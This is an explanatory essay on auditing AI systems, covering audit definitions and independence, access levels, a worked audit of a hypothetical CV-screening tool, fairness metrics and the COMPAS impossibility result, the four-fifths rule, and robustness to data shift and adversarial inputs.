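# Auditing AI systems for trustworthiness: what auditors are taught and what audits do in practice

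## What an audit of an AI system is and who carries one out

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an independent check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations. Its purpose is to hold somebody accountable for what the auditor finds. Companies, regulators, academics and journalists audit systems ranging from hiring software to chatbots.

AI auditing borrows from two older practices. Financial auditors inspect a company's books, which the company has to hand over. From the 1960s on, social scientists without inside access ran "audit studies" to find out whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa ties AI audits to those studies, since most AI auditors also work without the company's cooperation. Auditors who come from accounting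 or compliance assume the company will cooperate, so people who agree that AI needs auditing can have different work in mind.

### Audits and their neighbours

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or unstated objective.

- Independence means that the auditors stand apart from the team that built the system. They may work for the same company, provided the separation is real.
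- An identified target is a concrete system in use, or a close stand-in for one. Auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio, for example, tested the open-source model underneath it. A toy model that researchers train to illustrate a point does not qualify.
- Articulated expectations can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold.
- Accountability means that the findings feed some consequential judgement about the technology. Birhane and colleagues left many academic papers on fairness and safety out of their survey of audits because nothing of the kind was in view.

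*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), an open-access introduction by eleven authors who sign as the Marquand House Collective, gives a looser definition. As Diakopoulos (2026) quotes it in *Auditing AI Behavior*, an audit is "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. The quoted definition doesn't mention independence, although Diakopoulos credits the book with treating it as the main issue in deciding who should audit. The breadth probably suits the intended readers, whom Matias (2026), a co-author, describes in *Book: Auditing AI* as business and nonprofit leaders, lawyers, officials and journalists. They mostly need to commission or interpret audits. But on the quoted wording alone, a product team that tested its own software carefully would have audited it. Birhane and colleagues would disagree, and their narrower definition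 seems better if outsiders are to be able to rely on something called an audit.

An evaluation, by contrast, tests how a system behaves. It is usually the main part of an audit, and the technical work can be identical, but an evaluation can end with the measurement, without anyone judging or reporting the result. Diakopoulos suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" as a better term than "audit" when a product team checks its own work.

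Certification comes after an audit, and many audits end without it. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, a 2021 paper, treats the certificate as a way of documenting the confidence that an audit has produced. The European Union's AI Act adds a related legal process, conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale. Providers of hiring tools can generally do this assessment themselves, so a completed one does not imply that an independent auditor has examined the system.

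In an impact assessment, an organisation asks whom a system might affect and how, usually before it commits to the system. It can do this without a finished product to test or a threshold to test against.

These labels overlap in practice, and Bogen (2025) argues in *Assessing AI* that the goal of an exercise is a better guide than its name. Her example is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke bad outputs. To discover unforeseen harms, organisers need a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods. To check whether a particular safeguard holds, they do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. An organisation that orders "red teaming" without specifying its goal may well get the wrong kind of test.

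### First, second and third parties

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. An internal team does a first-party audit, a contractor does a second-party audit, and an outsider with no contractual relationship to the organisation does a third-party audit. Of the 152 people who answered the paper's survey, 56 had taken part in an AI audit, 12 of them as first parties, 16 as second parties and 11 as third parties.

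Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review, which became news in 2018, found that it discriminated against women. First-party auditors tend to have good access and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public seldom learns what they found. In a second-party audit, the researchers Wilson and Mislove worked under contract to examine the code of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, and test it on deliberately biased data. They published their methods and results in full. Members of the research community still objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had marketed the study as a "third-party audit" even though it had paid for the study and its own employees had co-written it. HireVue, another screening company, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of its contractor's audit and for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The best-known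 third-party audit is by the journalism group ProPublica, which analyzed a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

The dispute over pymetrics is partly about vocabulary, which writers on auditing use inconsistently. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the standard guidance for professional auditors, classifies certification audits as third-party. If a vendor pays a certification body to audit it, a professional auditor following ISO would call that a third-party audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues would have to call it second-party, because the auditor has a contract with the vendor. Birhane and colleagues would call the auditor "internal", a word they apply to anyone with a contractual relationship to the target, including the "independent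 auditors" that large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "third-party audit" without also knowing who chose the auditor and who paid.

### Targets, timing and access

Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes audits of the organisation that designs and supplies a model, of the model itself before release, and of an application built on it. It recommends coordinating all three, with the findings at each level informing the others, because one company now typically trains a general model that many others adapt, and no single audit catches everything. A model that behaves well in general tests can still behave badly in a particular product, and even a careful product team cannot fix problems that the model's supplier did not disclose.

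Before deployment, auditors can only test the uses they expect, but they can still prevent harm, and for rare or very dangerous failures this may be the only acceptable time to audit. After deployment, they can study how the system actually affected people, either once or continuously. Outside auditors mostly start after release because, as Diakopoulos points out, they get earlier access only if the company invites them or the law requires it.

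Then there is access, which limits what an auditor can find out. The usual terms, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define them, are these:

- With black-box access, auditors choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs.
- With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that it learned in training), and can train it further to see what changes.
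- With outside-the-box access, they see the surrounding information: training data, documentation, source code, details of deployment, the developer's own test results.

Grey-box access is a partial view of a system's internals. Outside-the-box access is independent of how much of the internals an auditor can see, since an auditor may see every training record and none of the weights, or the reverse. Definitions also vary. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access.

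Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but people disagree about how much more auditors need. They also note that AI is well suited to black-box testing. An auditor can put the same question to a program thousands of times and record exactly how it responds, which no one can do with a hiring manager.

### A CV-screening tool, stage by stage

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, divides an audit into five stages: scope, choice of standards, performance analysis, judgement and communication. It takes these from the framework in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed et al., 2024), which sorts 390 audit tools into seven stages, including separate ones for data collection and for advocacy after the results are out. The five stages are enough to follow a hypothetical case.

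An insurer has received 3,500 applications for claims-handling jobs in six months. Its screening tool scores each CV from 0 to 100, and recruiters open only those that score 70 or more. The vendor built the tool on another company's language model. The insurer hires a consultancy to audit the tool, so this is a second-party audit of a deployed AI application. The consultants can query the tool and read the insurer's job application records, but cannot see inside the model.

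The consultants first set the scope of the audit, which means deciding what to examine and which problems to look for. They decide to audit the cut-off at 70 as well as the score, because the cut-off determines who misses out on an interview. They choose to look at sex, career breaks and the layout of the CV. Disability should also be on the list, but the insurer has no data on it, so the consultants note the omission for their report.

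Next they choose standards. For sex they compare selection rates, the share of each group that gets past the cut-off. Dividing a group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio. Under a US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. For layout they decide that no more than 5% of CVs should move by more than five points when only the formatting changes. For career breaks they state that they have no agreed threshold. They do all this before anyone runs a test, which is the order Bogen recommends. An auditor who picks the threshold after seeing the data can make almost any system pass.

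In the performance analysis, the consultants test the system. They find that 600 of 2,000 men (30%) passed the cut-off, compared with 330 of 1,500 women (22%). The impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73, and with samples of this size the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The consultants then resubmit 200 CVs in a two-column layout, and the scores of 34 (17%) change by more than five points. Finally, they copy 300 CVs and add an eighteen-month career break to each copy, changing nothing else. Scores fall by six points on average, enough to put an applicant who would otherwise have scored 72 below the cut-off.

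In the judgement stage, the consultants have to decide what a ratio of 0.73 means. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the insurer might argue that the men who applied were better qualified. The career-break test weakens that defence, because the paired CVs had identical qualifications and women probably take more career breaks. The insurer also has no evidence that unbroken employment makes anyone better at handling claims. The consultants conclude that the tool fails on sex and on layout. They advise the insurer to stop using the cut-off until the vendor has fixed both, though another auditor with the same numbers might have asked only for monitoring.

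The last step is communicating the results. The report should state the version of the tool, the access the consultants had, the thresholds and the gap on disability. The insurer's contract probably determines who reads it. If only the personnel department sees the report, rejected applicants will never know there was anything to contest. Ojewale and colleagues found only two tools for communicating audit results in their set of 390.

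### What the EU's seven requirements leave to judgement

The consultants picked expectations they could test. A fuller list appears in the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019, which set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the guidelines as groundwork for the AI Act. Here are the seven requirements applied to the CV tool.

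| Requirement | What an auditor could count | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | How often recruiters overrule the score | Whether they have the time and standing to do so |
| Technical robustness and safety | Score changes when layout or wording changes | Which failures should stop use |
| Privacy and data governance | CVs kept past their deletion date | Whether the insurer should collect the data at all |
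| Transparency | Share of applicants told about the tool | Whether the explanation is of any use to them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Selection rates and impact ratios | What kind of fairness is due, and what gap the job could justify |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy used per thousand CVs | Effects on who finds work over many years |
| Accountability | Days taken to answer a complaint | Whether anyone bears a consequence |

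Only robustness and non-discrimination can be measured directly, in the sense that the number is close to the property described in the guidelines, and even then someone must set the threshold. For the other requirements, the count is a proxy, sometimes a poor one. For example, recruiters who never overrule the score may be deferring to it blindly, or they may simply agree with it. Diakopoulos notes that some societal effects may escape auditing because they appear only over long periods.

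### Four views of what shows a system to be trustworthy

Many computer scientists consider a system trustworthy if it passes tests with measurable results, and computing students learn to design and run these tests. Standards bodies and professional auditors examine the organisation, because they hold that sound policies, clear roles and good records keep a system trustworthy after testing ends. Trainee auditors learn to check for these. Ethicists who assess AI case by case hold that trustworthiness depends on the setting and on whose interests are at stake, so students of applied ethics learn to weigh conflicting values together with specialists from other fields. Researchers and journalists who investigate from outside accept as evidence only what they can establish without relying on the company's word, and they teach their methods to others in their fields.

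## Trustworthiness as measured performance: testing for fairness

Computer scientists who trust measured tests argue that other people can check the results. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool advanced 30% of men and 22% of women, someone else with the same records can repeat the calculation, compare the result with last year's, and object to the auditor's method. A report that says only that the company takes fairness seriously gives them no calculation to check. In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, the syllabus for a University of Pennsylvania course, Kearns (2026) introduces the subject as "the social and human problems that can arise from algorithms" and calls the course "first and foremost a science or engineering course". On this view, engineers can define, measure and reduce unfairness, or much of it.

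The best evidence for the argument is probably the dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending that ProPublica examined in 2016. ProPublica published its data and code. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, responded with its own calculations, and academics then reanalyzed the data and worked out why the two sides disagreed. Kearns still assigns the papers from both sides and goes through the dataset in lectures.

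### What computing students learn

Kearns's students need some statistics and machine learning to follow the course. They spend about three lectures on COMPAS and about eight on what the syllabus calls the science of fair machine learning. They study mathematical definitions of fairness, proofs that some of the definitions conflict, and algorithms that train or adjust a model to satisfy one of them. They do coding assignments and take closed-book exams. The course meets the engineering ethics requirement for several Penn degrees, so this mathematics may be most of the ethics that some students formally study.

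Other courses divide their time differently. UMass's *Trustworthy & Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a graduate course from autumn 2025, teaches model evaluation, causal discovery, explainability, fairness and some law. University of Michigan, Dearborn's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives fairness one topic in ten and spends much more time on attacks against models. But a student of any of these courses should know a handful of fairness metrics, nearly all of which come from one small table.

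### The confusion matrix and four definitions of fairness

Suppose a tool selects or rejects each applicant, and an auditor later finds out who was really qualified. Everyone then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Not qualified** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

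The auditor fills in one such table for each group and calculates some rates:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that is qualified: (TP + FN) / everyone in the group.
- The selection rate is (TP + FP) / everyone in the group.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects: TP / (TP + FN). The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects: FP / (FP + TN).
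- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected people who are qualified: TP / (TP + FP).

A definition of fairness requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Below, P(x | y) means the probability of x among people for whom y is true.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B), and the same again for unqualified people. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the qualified.
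- Predictive parity requires equal precision: P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B).
- Calibration applies to the score itself. For every score s, P(qualified | score s, A) = P(qualified | score s, B).

The names of fairness criteria vary. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "statistical parity" for demographic parity and "error rate balance" for equalised odds. Chouldechova also warns that a score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, although the two criteria look similar. If scores of 75 and 95 each mean the same thing for men and women, the selected men may still be better qualified on average because a larger share of them scored 95.

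These metrics need different data, so auditors often choose between them based on the data they have. Demographic parity requires only the tool's decisions and the applicants' groups. Predictive parity also requires knowing how well the selected people did the job, which an employer can learn in time. Equalised odds requires knowing, in addition, how well the rejected applicants would have done it, which no employer finds out. The consultants who audited the insurer's CV tool could therefore calculate an impact ratio but not a false negative rate. Paired tests, in which an auditor changes only the name on a CV, avoid the problem because they don't need outcomes.

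### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tool selects people from two groups of 1,000. Half of group A is qualified, compared with a fifth of group B. The tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
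| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The vendor could truthfully say that the tool is equally good at finding qualified people in both groups, and that its recommendations are equally reliable for both. But the tool fails equalised odds, because an unqualified member of A is four times as likely to be recommended as an unqualified member of B. It also fails demographic parity by a wide margin, with an impact ratio of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4.

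The vendor could try to fix this by selecting 160 unqualified members of B instead of 40, which would equalise the false positive rates. The tool would then satisfy equalised odds. But only 160 of the 320 people selected from B would be qualified, so precision for B would drop to 0.5, and the impact ratio would still be only 0.64.

Demographic parity has larger drawbacks. If the tool selects 500 people from B to match A, at most 200 of them can be qualified. The vendor could instead cut the number selected from A to 200. If precision stayed the same, 160 of those would be qualified, so a qualified member of A would have a 32% chance of selection, compared with 80% for a qualified member of B.

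### COMPAS and the impossibility result

COMPAS rated defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

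Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. COMPAS therefore satisfied predictive parity. Academic critics of ProPublica added that the score was also well calibrated.

Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and confirmed the figures cited by both ProPublica and its critics. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity if "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above a higher cut-off. Its error rates differed between the two groups at every cut-off, including 7, which some critics had preferred to ProPublica's 4.

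Chouldechova then showed that this combination was no accident. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. In a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The number of true positives is TP = N × p × (1 − FNR).
2. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. There are N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend (or, in hiring, who are not qualified), so FPR = FP / (N × (1 − p)).

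Put the first line into the second and the second into the third, and N cancels:

**FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

In the worked example, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B, as in the table.

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only p / (1 − p) can still differ on the right-hand side. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool produces no false positives or never identifies a true positive. Outside those two cases, a more accurate model can shrink the gap but cannot close it while precision and the false negative rate stay equal across the groups. Kearns also assigns a paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who proved a similar conflict for calibration at about the same time.

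In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p / (1 − p) is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have been about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. ProPublica's ratio was nearly 2 because Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate. Most of the disparity that ProPublica reported therefore follows from the difference in base rates once the score satisfies predictive parity.

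I don't think this clears COMPAS, and the algebra certainly doesn't require anyone to prefer predictive parity.

A court could decide that wrongly labelling people as dangerous is the worse error and give up some predictive parity to reduce it. The base rates are also open to challenge because they count only recorded reoffending. If police are more likely to catch or charge Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and the identity holds whether or not the data are accurate.

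Chouldechova then calculates how unequal error rates affect penalties, using a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk the longer of two penalties and everyone else the shorter. The average gap between groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of a high-risk rating. If a high-risk rating adds twelve months, the false positive rates from the worked example mean that people in group A who would not have reoffended serve 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in group B.

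### The four-fifths rule

In US hiring, auditors usually report the impact ratio and compare it with 0.8. The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces federal law on job discrimination. The EEOC's regulation (2024 edition) applies the threshold only "generally" and allows exceptions in both directions.

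In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing by the highest rate gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 for the last three groups, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

The agencies describe the 0.8 threshold as a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a conclusive test. Their own example shows how it can mislead. Suppose a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the agencies would treat the ban as having an adverse impact. When a tool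 selects nearly everyone, an auditor should probably compare rejection rates as well.

Even a ratio well below 0.8 does not establish unlawful discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on job discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can then point to an equally effective alternative that does less harm. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, complain that computer scientists have reduced this procedure to one ratio and named the ratio "disparate impact". Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to this ratio. They also have to decide whom to compare, which no formula can do for them. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, the right comparison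 might be with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City.

The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since issued a rule removing references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027.

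Title VII has not changed, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and the Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. Local rules, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits, still use impact ratios. A separate EEOC proposal may matter more to auditors than what happens to the 0.8 threshold, because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity, and nobody can calculate a ratio without them.

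### Sampling error

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is exactly 0.8, but another 200 applicants from the same population would probably produce a different figure. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is:

**√(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158**

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.36. Dividing and multiplying 0.8 by that factor gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are therefore compatible with both a serious disadvantage and a slight advantage for women. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.73 to 0.88.

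The insurer's CV tool had a ratio of 0.73, with an interval from about 0.65 to 0.82. The consultants could be confident that women were passing the cut-off at a lower rate than men, since the whole interval lies below 1. They could be less confident that the underlying ratio was below 0.8, which the interval includes. An auditor who reports only that the tool "failed the four-fifths rule" leaves out this difference in confidence.

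*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* finds that the rule, used mechanically, misses many real disparities and flags fair practices as unfair a substantial fraction of the time. For instance, if two groups of 100 applicants each have a true selection rate of 20%, chance alone will put one group's rate below four-fifths of the other's about four times in ten.

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives a small example of the same problem. An employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, women's selection rate would have been twice men's. The agencies would not treat such a result as adverse impact without more evidence, such as figures over a longer period.

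Significance tests often fail to confirm even large real differences in small samples, which is why the agencies chose a rule of thumb. In very large samples, the tests also detect differences that hardly matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ by far more than chance would explain, though the impact ratio is 0.98. The Guidelines' test for smaller differences is therefore whether they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. An auditor can address both by reporting the ratio with its interval and the underlying counts. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), the agency's guidance on AI hiring tools, suggests that employers ask vendors whether they relied on the four-fifths rule or on statistical significance.

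### Groups within groups

A tool can pass the four-fifths test for sex and for race separately and still treat people who belong to two disadvantaged groups unfairly. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. It has selected 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.8, and the figures for white and Black applicants are the same. Both ratios meet the four-fifths threshold, but Black women are selected at only 0.6 times the rate of each of the other three groups.

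The EEOC's older *Questions & Answers* says employers need not make such comparisons, on the ground that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The example shows why that assumption is risky. But the EEOC's 2023 guidance said that a tool could have an unlawful adverse impact on a combination such as Asian women. Kearns's students read about methods for preventing "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair on each characteristic separately but treats some combinations badly.

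But dividing people more finely increases sampling error. The interval around the ratio of 0.6 for Black women runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. If the insurer had recorded five yes-or-no characteristics for its 3,500 applicants, the 32 combinations would average about 109 people each, and some of their ratios would probably fall below 0.8 by chance. An auditor can reduce the problem by naming the most important combinations before looking at the results, and treating any others that stand out as reasons to collect more data.

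### Fairness toolkits

Students and auditors rarely program these metrics from scratch. Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas are free software packages that calculate them from a table of decisions, outcomes and group labels. AI Fairness 360 began at IBM and also includes many methods for altering data or models to reduce disparities. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, began as an audit tool that compares each group with a reference group. Fairlearn began at Microsoft and is still under active development; piwheels' *fairlearn* lists version 0.14.0, from June 2026. Its user guide covers intersecting groups and confidence intervals, so students who use it should be able to include both.

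The packages can produce different results from the same data, even when they appear to measure the same thing. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the majority group, 60% of one minority and 45% of another. Fairlearn's demographic parity ratio divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.75. In Aequitas, with the majority as the reference group, the ratio for the second minority is 45 / 50 = 0.9. In AI Fairness 360, a user might label the majority "privileged" and put both minorities in the "unprivileged" group. If the minorities are equally large, their combined selection rate is 52.5%, and the ratio of 52.5 / 50 = 1.05 no longer shows the second minority's disadvantage.

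Only the first calculation follows the four-fifths rule, which compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. Watkins and colleagues trace the problem to a definition in the fairness literature that put the majority group in the denominator, as if the majority always had the highest rate. They object to toolkits that build in the 0.8 threshold, because users may take the output for a legal conclusion. Their criticism is fair, though it applies more to how people read the number than to the calculation. Readers can redo the division if a report states the reference group and the selection rates.

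### Choosing a metric

Critics of measurement are right that choosing a metric is a value judgement, though they often also conclude that the numbers only appear objective. Chouldechova, whose paper is mostly probability, describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Some teachers include this point in their courses. The module *A deeper look at audits* covers COMPAS and fairness toolkits, and also has a session on what students miss when they look at fairness purely statistically.

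How much harm each kind of error does depends on what happens to the people a tool selects. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, a false positive seriously harms the defendant. If it leads to extra support, as with some scores used in supervising offenders after conviction, a false negative may harm the person more. Chouldechova regards demographic parity as well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Choosing the cut-off for a high-risk rating also involves weighing the two errors against each other. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Courts that accepted opposite ends of that range would set very different cut-offs.

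Some disagreements are about more than which metric to use. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to holding employers liable for unequal outcomes alone, and argues that this pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The same concern applies to the technical fixes that students learn. One well-known method achieves equalised odds by setting different cut-offs for different groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers to set different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

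Defenders of measurement can reply that somebody has to make these judgements anyway, and that numbers make them easier to see. Before anyone compared COMPAS's error rates with its precision, a court could have called the system fair without realising it was favouring one meaning of fairness over another. A judge or legislator can now say which errors they are prepared to accept, and critics can hold them to that answer. An expert panel that declares a system "fair on balance" may have made the same trade-off without noticing.

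The reply works only if the auditor shows the metrics a system fails as well as those it passes. The vendor in the worked example could advertise equal precision and omit the impact ratio of 0.4. Publishing the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group would prevent this, because readers could then calculate every metric described here except calibration, which also requires the scores. Where outcomes for rejected people are missing, the auditor can at least publish the selection counts and state which error rates cannot be calculated.

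Readers would also need to know how the auditor decided who was "qualified". If the label comes from managers' past ratings and those managers underrated women, a tool can satisfy equalised odds perfectly and still reproduce their prejudice. The confusion matrix would not reveal this, so the auditor would have to examine how the managers made their ratings or find another measure of good work.

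## Trustworthiness as measured performance: testing for robustness

A fairness metric describes decisions that a tool has already made. To assess its future decisions, an auditor also has to find out how the tool responds to changes. The consultants who audited the insurer's CV tool found that changing only the layout of a CV altered some of the scores.

Courses use the word "robustness" for at least three properties:

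- Accuracy under natural change. The data drift away from what the developer trained and tested on, without anyone intending it. Computer scientists call this distribution shift.
- Resistance to deliberate small changes. Someone alters an input slightly to get a different output. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples.
- Consistency. The system gives the same answer when the same question comes again, or comes in different words.

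A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a formula that counts years of experience will always give the same CV the same score, but an applicant can easily game it, and it will mislead recruiters if the job changes.

Many courses concentrate on deliberate attacks. A 2021 Stanford course introduced robustness in terms of adversarial attacks and defences. *Trustworthy AI*, an elective at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, starts with how systems fail "under adversarial conditions" and has students use attack toolkits from IBM and Microsoft. UCLA Extension's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) spends one of its eleven weeks on security testing and red-teaming, but has no week named after distribution shift. Attacks make good lab exercises, but a hiring tool is probably more likely to go wrong because the applicants or the job have changed than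 because someone attacked it.

### When the data change

A developer usually tests a model on examples set aside from the data used to build it. The resulting accuracy is an estimate for new cases of the same kind in the same proportions. If x is the input and y the correct answer, three things can change after release:

- The mix of inputs, P(x), changes while each input still has the same correct answer (covariate shift).
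- The share of each answer, P(y), changes while the inputs within each class look as they did before (label shift).
- The relation between them, P(y | x), changes, so that the same CV now indicates a better or worse candidate (concept shift).

Suppose a tool judges 95% of single-column CVs correctly and 70% of two-column ones. On a test set that is 90% single-column and 10% two-column, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 92.5%. If a two-column template becomes popular and half of applicants use it, accuracy falls to 82.5%, although the model hasn't changed. If the auditor reports accuracy for each layout, rather than only the 92.5%, the insurer can work out the overall accuracy for any mix of the two.

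Label shift can do as much damage. In the earlier fairness example, half of group A was qualified, and the tool had a precision of 0.8 for that group. If a recession brings in many more unqualified applicants and the qualified share drops to a fifth, the same true and false positive rates give a precision of 0.5, so half the people selected are unqualified.

Concept shift is harder to deal with, because reweighting old results will not reveal it. If the insurer moves claims handling from letters to telephone calls, the auditor needs new evidence about who does the job well, and the insurer can collect that evidence only for the people it hires.

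Auditors can prepare for all three by splitting the data by time. They test a model built on applications up to 2024 on those from 2025, which is closer to how the insurer will use it than a random split with both years in each half. After release, the insurer can monitor the mix of inputs without waiting for outcomes. A change in the mix is a reason to test again, though accuracy may be unaffected.

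### The worst case

With natural change, an auditor wants to know how often a system fails. With an adversary, the question is whether a damaging change exists at all, because the adversary will look for it. Researchers write the worst-case loss for an input x as:

**max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change to the input is δ, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. Ordinary testing sets δ to zero. Averaging the worst-case loss over a test set gives the model's robust loss. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, that average is the share of inputs for which some allowed change produces an error.

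Somebody has to choose ε and how to measure the size of a change. One common measure is the largest change to any single number in the input, and another is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the old input and the new one. A model that is robust under one measure can be fragile under the other. The usual aim is to allow only changes so small that a person would still give the same answer. Deciding how small that is requires judgement, much like choosing 0.8 in the four-fifths rule.

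Testers usually can't calculate the maximum exactly for a large neural network, so they search for a δ that causes an error. Finding one shows that the network isn't robust for that input, but failing to find one shows little, because there are so many possible changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and even if each could only go up or down by one step, there would be 2 to the power of 150,528 possible changes. If a tester tries 1,000 of these at random and none causes an error, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of them do. But an adversary needs only one, and won't choose it at random. Some defences also make errors harder to find without removing them, so a tester with a better method finds them later.

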